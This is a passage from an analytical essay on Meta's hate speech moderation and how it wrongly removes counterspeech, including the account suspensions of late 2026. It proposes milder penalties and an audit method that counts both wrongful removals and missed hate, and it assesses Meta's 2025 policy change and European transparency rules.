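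| No Kings, an American protest movement | Offline for about 90 minutes on 17 October | Very frequent posting; a day later, rapid automated reading of other accounts |
| President Lula's campaign in Brazil | Limits on its accounts in October, before the runoff election | Fraud policies, for the advertising accounts; Meta blamed technical errors |
| Anthem Orlando, an LGBTQ+ nightclub | Suspended on 20 October | The Community Standards in general |

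Meta suspended the No Kings account at the height of a national day of protest. It first attributed the suspension to posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency, as Legum reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026). The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. Under either of Meta's explanations, the software responded to the pattern of activity, not to what the posts said. A busy #iamhere action could look similar, and a better hate speech detector would not protect it.

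In Brazil, the electoral court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat both presidential candidates equally. According to the Oversight Board (2026), Meta had enforced its fraud policies too broadly against Lula's advertising accounts. Meta denied favouring either candidate, but Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the two, which undermined the explanation that they were technical.

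The LGBTQ+ suspensions are harder to assess because the notices explained little. The Stud's owners said Meta had mistaken posts promoting trans events for human trafficking (Ruskin, *Stud Asks Meta For Help With Instagram Suspension*, 2026). Meta reversed that suspension after local politicians objected (Pho, *After outcry, Meta reverses suspension of SoMa queer bar's Instagram page*, 2026). Anthem Orlando's owner said the notice named no post or policy. The club appealed the same day, then lost a replacement account too (The Advocate, *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?*, 2026).

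In November the advocacy group GLAAD launched a campaign with All Out and Repro Uncensored to have accounts like these restored. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reports that Repro Uncensored counted more than 50 LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in a single week, and that people who open new accounts have to rebuild their following from nothing. The count comes from campaigners and includes no comparison with other kinds of account. Meta says claims that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless".

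By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and Meta aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, as Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

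Models could make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still make more on counterspeech. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, five of them on counterspeech, and models make 87, 15 of them on counterspeech. Switching to the models would cut total mistakes by 13% but triple the number affecting counterspeakers.

### Milder penalties

A platform can reduce the harm of its mistakes without becoming any better at spotting rebuttals, by changing what happens after a removal.

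The simplest change is to replace early strikes with warnings. When Meta relaxed its penalty scale in 2023, it said that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. This suggests that most people don't need a harsher penalty, although some of the 80% may have posted less or never broken a rule. But users can get a fresh set of warnings by opening new accounts, so warnings suit minor insults and established accounts better than threats or day-old accounts.

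When a reviewer decides that an author quoted a slur to oppose it, the platform can mask the word without penalizing her. Her reply and the replies beneath it stay up, and she has no violation on her record. The platform should not add a strike as well, because that would punish her for a post it has just judged to be permitted.

Holding back the strike while an appeal is open can spare a counterspeaker a penalty that a later correction can't undo. If an appeal takes ten days, a counterspeaker on her ninth strike will have served her seven-day restriction before the platform agrees that she did nothing wrong. In the Kenyan slur case, the comment stayed down for five months.

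But hateful users would appeal everything to gain time. Someone who posts three attacks a day could publish 30 before the first appeal ended. A platform could delay strikes for only one or two appeals at a time, allow no delay for the most severe violations, and apply the strike as soon as an appeal fails. A user who appeals in bad faith would then gain a few days at most.

The strongest case is for erasing the strike when the platform reverses a removal, because the platform has already concluded that the author broke no rule. Hateful users benefit only when the reversal is itself a mistake. But the platform has to undo everything the strike caused. If a wrongful third strike made a later, deserved strike count as the seventh instead of the sixth, the platform should also lift the one-day ban that followed. It should make the account eligible for recommendations again, and it should make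 all these corrections automatically, even when a reviewer or an audit finds the mistake without an appeal. Erasing strikes doesn't help authors whose wrongful removals nobody reviews.

Before suspending an account, a platform could have one person review all of the account's strikes together. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Few users could expect a review that fast, but suspensions are much rarer than removals, so slower reviews might be practical for ordinary accounts. A reviewer who sees ten removed replies, each repeating words from the hateful post above it, could recognise a counterspeaker whom ten separate reviewers had missed. The same check would expose a user who insults a different nationality in each supposed rebuttal.

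## Measuring wrongful removals without losing sight of missed hate

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many rebuttals they remove as hate speech. When the Oversight Board asked Meta to find out, the company didn't have the records to work out a figure.

Reviewers at Meta record only whether a post violates the rules, so a rebuttal full of quoted slurs that they leave up gets the same label as any other permitted post. In January 2022 Meta told the Board that its automated systems also did not identify posts that fell under an exception or record why they had found a post harmless. Meta had no ready sample of permitted rebuttals for testing its reviewers or software, and someone would have had to assemble one by hand.

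Meta checks its hate speech enforcement as a whole, partly by comparing decisions with those of expert reviewers. The Oversight Board considered this insufficient because a system can do well on average and badly on a small but important category. Suppose users post 1,000 rebuttals in a month, and a platform removes 800 of them among 100,000 total removals, with no other mistakes. Its precision, the share of removals that were correct, is 99.2%, even though it removed 80% of the rebuttals.

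### What the Board asked for and what Meta tested

After the wampum belt case in 2021, the Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it applied the exceptions for condemning hate, raising awareness of it, and using hateful words self-referentially or in an empowering way. It also wanted to know whether reviewers did worse on posts from outside their own region. The Board asked Meta to publish a summary of the results and say whether it would repeat the assessment regularly.

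In its first reply, Meta objected that its rules had no separate exception for art or for speech about human rights, so it could test only the exceptions in general. It also said that its policy specialists would have to agree on the correct label for every post in the sample, which had to be large enough to give meaningful results.

By May 2022 Meta had a more ambitious plan, which was to count the posts it left up and record which exception applied to each by the end of the year (Meta, 2022). Three months later it had dropped this plan and reported that it had instead tested only whether accuracy varied with reviewers' location (Meta, 2022). The test used 20 samples of hate speech content from one of Meta's busiest markets for such posts, and reviewers at five sites gave 3,000 responses. Accuracy differed by no more than about 5% between sites, which was not statistically significant, and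 Meta declared the work complete.

Meta's updates of 2022 and 2023 include no other result from the exercise, and this one doesn't answer the Board's main question. The test compared the sites with one another, so it would have shown no difference if reviewers at all five had wrongly removed the same rebuttal every time. Meta also didn't publish the accuracy rate or say whether any of the 20 samples contained counterspeech. It described its precision on hate speech as "consistently very high" but gave the figures only to the Board, in confidence.

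In January 2023, the Oversight Board (2023) recorded that Meta had reported carrying out the recommendation but had published nothing to demonstrate it. In a later table, the Board upgraded this to "Implementation demonstrated through published information" without giving a reason. It may have decided that the location test was enough. According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the categories measure the company's progress in carrying out what the Board recommended, so the rating doesn't show that Meta applies the exceptions accurately.

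The Board had also asked Meta for error rates by country and language for each rule. By January 2023, Meta had reported progress but had not provided the figures. The Board had also asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta said it was doing so but had published no evidence of this.

Meta's objection that recording exceptions would take reviewers too long also looks weaker because Meta later evidently thought that tagging might be practical for at least one exception. In November 2022, Meta (2022) said it expected to explore tags that would let reviewers mark a post as permitted news reporting under its policy on dangerous organisations. The plan depended on a change to that policy, and in its May 2023 update, Meta (2023) mentioned only possible new software to track the exception.

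### An audit that counts both errors

A platform doesn't need to record a reason for every decision to measure its mistakes. It can label a sample afterwards, roughly as follows.

1. Draw two random samples from the same month, one of posts the platform removed as hate speech and one of posts that a user reported or a detector flagged but the platform left up. Do this promptly, since detectors' scores may not survive for long. Meta told the Board that it keeps them for at least 90 days.
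2. Recover the context of each post, including its caption, its images and the post it answers. Mix the two samples together and hide what the platform decided, because labellers who know that a post came down will tend to look for a reason.
3. Have at least three trained people who know the language and region label each post separately. Ask them whether it opposes hate, and then whether its own words attack people because of a protected characteristic.
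4. Keep every vote, not just the majority.
5. Scale the results up to all the posts from which the samples came, and report wrongful removals and missed hate side by side, by language and by target group.

In an invented example, a platform removes 100,000 posts and leaves up another 400,000 that someone had reported or a detector had flagged. Auditors label 400 posts from each group, counting hostile rebuttals as hate.

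| Majority label | Removed: in sample | Removed: estimated total | Left up: in sample | Left up: estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 340 | 85,000 | 40 | 40,000 |
| Rebuttal | 40 | 10,000 | 120 | 120,000 |
| Other permitted speech | 20 | 5,000 | 240 | 240,000 |

Forty rebuttals in a sample of 400 removals is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 percentage points, so rebuttals probably make up between 7% and 13% of all removals.

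The chance that the platform removes a rebuttal is a different figure from that 10%, and the auditors need the second sample to estimate it. That sample suggests that 120,000 rebuttals stayed up, so the platform removed 10,000 of about 130,000, or 7.7%. Its false-positive rate for permitted posts of all kinds was 4%, so it removed rebuttals at about twice the average rate. The platform also left up 40,000 of 125,000 hateful posts, or 32%. An audit of removals alone would have missed this larger problem.

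The second sample has to come from posts that people or software have flagged, because hate is rare among the rest. Meta's public measure of the violations it misses is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a rule. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at eight or nine views in every 10,000. At that rate, a random sample of 400 views would have about a 70% chance of containing no violations. But an audit of flagged posts misses hate that nobody noticed. Prevalence can partly fill this gap, although it counts views rather than posts and doesn't measure wrongful removals.

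Breaking the results down by language leaves few removals in each. If the 400 removals cover ten languages equally, each has 40, and finding four rebuttals among 40 is consistent with a true share of about 4% to 23%. A margin of 3 points in every language would require around 4,000 labelled removals across the ten. A platform could reasonably start with the languages in which it has the fewest reviewers, and combine several months of removals for the smaller ones. Wrongful removals and missed hate also both need to be measured for each target group, because a detector that rarely flags rebuttals about migrants may also be missing hate against them.

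Disagreement between labellers can matter more than sample size. Suppose three labellers review 400 removed posts, and the majority calls 40 of them rebuttals. All three agree on only 26 of those, and one labeller sees a rebuttal in another 18 posts that the majority called hate. The share of removals that were rebuttals is then 6.5% if the auditors count only unanimous cases, and 14.5% if they count every case in which anyone saw one. The report should give both figures. Meta already requires at least three reviewers to agree on a violation before it adds certain content to the banks it uses to remove copies automatically. An audit could use a similar process, but it should keep the split votes that Meta's process discards, since those posts show where the rule itself is unclear.

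Two of Meta's objections are still partly valid. Its specialists would have to spend time on difficult posts, and labellers would sometimes be inconsistent. But an audit of 800 posts with three labellers each would need 2,400 judgements, fewer than the 3,000 responses Meta collected to compare its five sites. Each judgement would take longer, though, because the labeller would have to read the thread.

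### Why successful appeals are a poor substitute

Platforms already count the removals they reverse on appeal, but this figure misses the wrongful removals they uphold. Meta rejected the artist's appeal over the wampum belt post, for example, so a count of successful appeals would have treated the removal as correct. The post would have entered the statistics as a mistake only because the Oversight Board selected the case.

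The number of reversals depends on how many mistakes the platform made, how many users appeal, and how many of those appeals succeed. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in one language. Half the users appeal and 60% of them win, so the platform reverses 300 removals. In another language it wrongly removes 2,000 posts, but only 15% of the users appeal and 40% of them win, so it reverses 120. A platform that judged itself by reversals would send more reviewers to the first language, even though it made twice as many mistakes in the second.

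Reversals can also rise because reviewers restore hateful posts by mistake, and each of these is then counted as a wrongful removal. They can fall because the appeal option has become harder to find or because reviewers have become less willing to disagree with a colleague.

The number of strikes removed doesn't measure mistakes either. According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, more than 7.1 million Facebook users in one three-month period of early 2025 were eligible to have a strike for a first, non-severe violation removed by completing a short course. Turner presents this as part of Meta's work on reducing over-enforcement, but a user who had posted something hateful was as eligible as one whose rebuttal Meta had misread.

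### Meta's January 2025 change as a test

In January 2025 Meta changed both its hate speech rules and how it enforced them. Under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", it limited automated detection to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report the post. It also said it would require a much higher degree of confidence before its software took a post down.

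Requiring more confidence before removing a post leaves up more rebuttals and more hate. Waiting for user reports before acting has a less predictable effect. It makes rebuttals that nobody reports safer, but the people most likely to report a rebuttal are those it rebuts, and a volunteer who enters a hostile thread may be reported by a dozen of them.

Meta said at the time that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Later that spring, it said in its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. It also reported little change in the prevalence of most kinds of violating content, but a small rise in bullying and harassment.

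Both figures on mistakes cover all of Meta's rules, so they don't measure how many hate speech removals were mistakes, let alone how many rebuttals were wrongly removed. The first figure is also hard to compare with Meta's 2022 description of its precision on hate speech as very high. Both could be true if most of the mistakes fell under other rules, but outsiders can't check.

A platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a day, of which 850 are hateful and 150 are permitted. If it halves its removals without getting better at telling the two apart, it takes down 425 hateful posts and 75 permitted ones. Mistakes fall by 50%, the same drop Meta announced, but 15% of removals are still wrong and another 425 hateful posts stay up each day. Outsiders could judge the change only if Meta published the number of correct removals alongside the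 number of mistakes. Meta's rewritten rules also complicate the comparison, because a post that was a correct removal in December could be a mistake in February even if nobody read it differently.

### What the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published the best-known estimate of missed hate. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before Meta eased its content moderation and the six months after. Hateful comments rose from about 6,900 to 30,000, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Abusive comments of all kinds rose from roughly 24,000 to 78,000, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation,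 report finds*. Violent threats quadrupled.

Hutchinson's article summarises this as hateful comments on Facebook having quadrupled since 2025, but the data cover only comments under politicians' posts. Those posts attract people who are angry about politics, so they may be a poor guide to comments in a neighbourhood group or under a teenager's photograph.

The totals are also counts, not rates, so if people wrote more comments to these politicians after January 2025, some of the increase would have happened under any rules. For example, if three million of the comments came before the change and five million after it, the hateful share would have risen from 0.23% to 0.6%, a factor of about 2.6 instead of more than four. Volume would explain the whole rise only if around 1.5 million comments came before the change and 6.5 million after it, which seems unlikely.

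Politics is a more serious rival explanation. The first six months included a presidential election and a new administration took office in the second, so the targets, the issues and the people commenting could all have changed. Comparing these comments with those on the same politicians' accounts on a platform that had not changed its rules would help to separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of political events. The rise would also look steeper than it was if the researchers collected all the comments at once, because there would have been more time for the older ones to be deleted.

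CCDH used AI software to identify comments that would break Meta's rules, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*. If the software makes the usual mistake of reading counterspeech as hate, some of the comments it counted as hateful are rebuttals. This error wouldn't cancel out between the two periods, because Meta's change should have left more rebuttals up, and the software would have counted them as a rise in hate. Part of the harm CCDH measured could then be the improvement Meta was aiming for. It can hardly be a large part, since most of the roughly 23,000 additional hateful comments would have to be misread rebuttals. But people would have to read a sample to find out how many were.

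An earlier study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, adds some support. It covered 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025 and found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment, The Jerusalem Post reported. However, it is limited to the same narrow setting and has only a short period before the change for comparison.

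This is fairly good evidence that abuse of American politicians increased on Facebook, and weaker evidence that Meta's change caused most of the increase. Neither Meta's nor the campaigners' figures separate out rebuttals, so it is impossible to say how many counterspeakers' posts the change saved, or how much additional hate it allowed for each one. The Oversight Board urged Meta to assess the effects of its new rules and report publicly every six months, according to Awe. The audit described above would measure both if Meta drew samples from before and after January 2025 and had people label each sample under the old rules and again under the new ones. Comparing the two sets of labels would show the effect of the rewritten rules, and comparing the two periods under the same rules would show the effect of enforcement. It may already be too late, though, to recover posts from the earlier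 period.

### What European transparency rules reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish much more than they used to, including how many posts they removed, how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated systems. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

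Data reported under these rules can show that a platform reverses more removals in one language than in another, or relies on software for most of its hate speech decisions. Such differences suggest where to audit. But the rules have no category for rebuttals, so removed counterspeech looks the same in the data as removed hate. The Act also doesn't define how to calculate an error rate. A platform that reports the share of automated removals it later reversed is in effect reporting appeal outcomes, with all their faults.

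The EU's public database of removal explanations doesn't include the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a removal was right. It also covers only restrictions, so it doesn't show missed hate. When a platform leaves up a hateful post that a user has reported, the user should receive a decision, but no entry appears in the database.

Two other parts of the Act are more promising. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit each year, and researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data to study risks, including risks to freedom of expression. A researcher could in principle request the two samples that the audit needs. Privacy would be an obstacle, because the people who wrote the removed posts may not want strangers to read them. The platform can also object to a request.

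An auditor would also have to check that the company had done what it reported. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, offers regulators lessons from the Oversight Board's experience of verifying Meta's progress. Meta's response to the wampum belt recommendation is a useful warning. The company set out to measure how well it applied its exceptions, but it measured something easier and then ended its work on the recommendation. A regulator could prevent this by specifying in advance which posts the audit must sample, who will label them, and that the platform must publish both error rates whatever the results.
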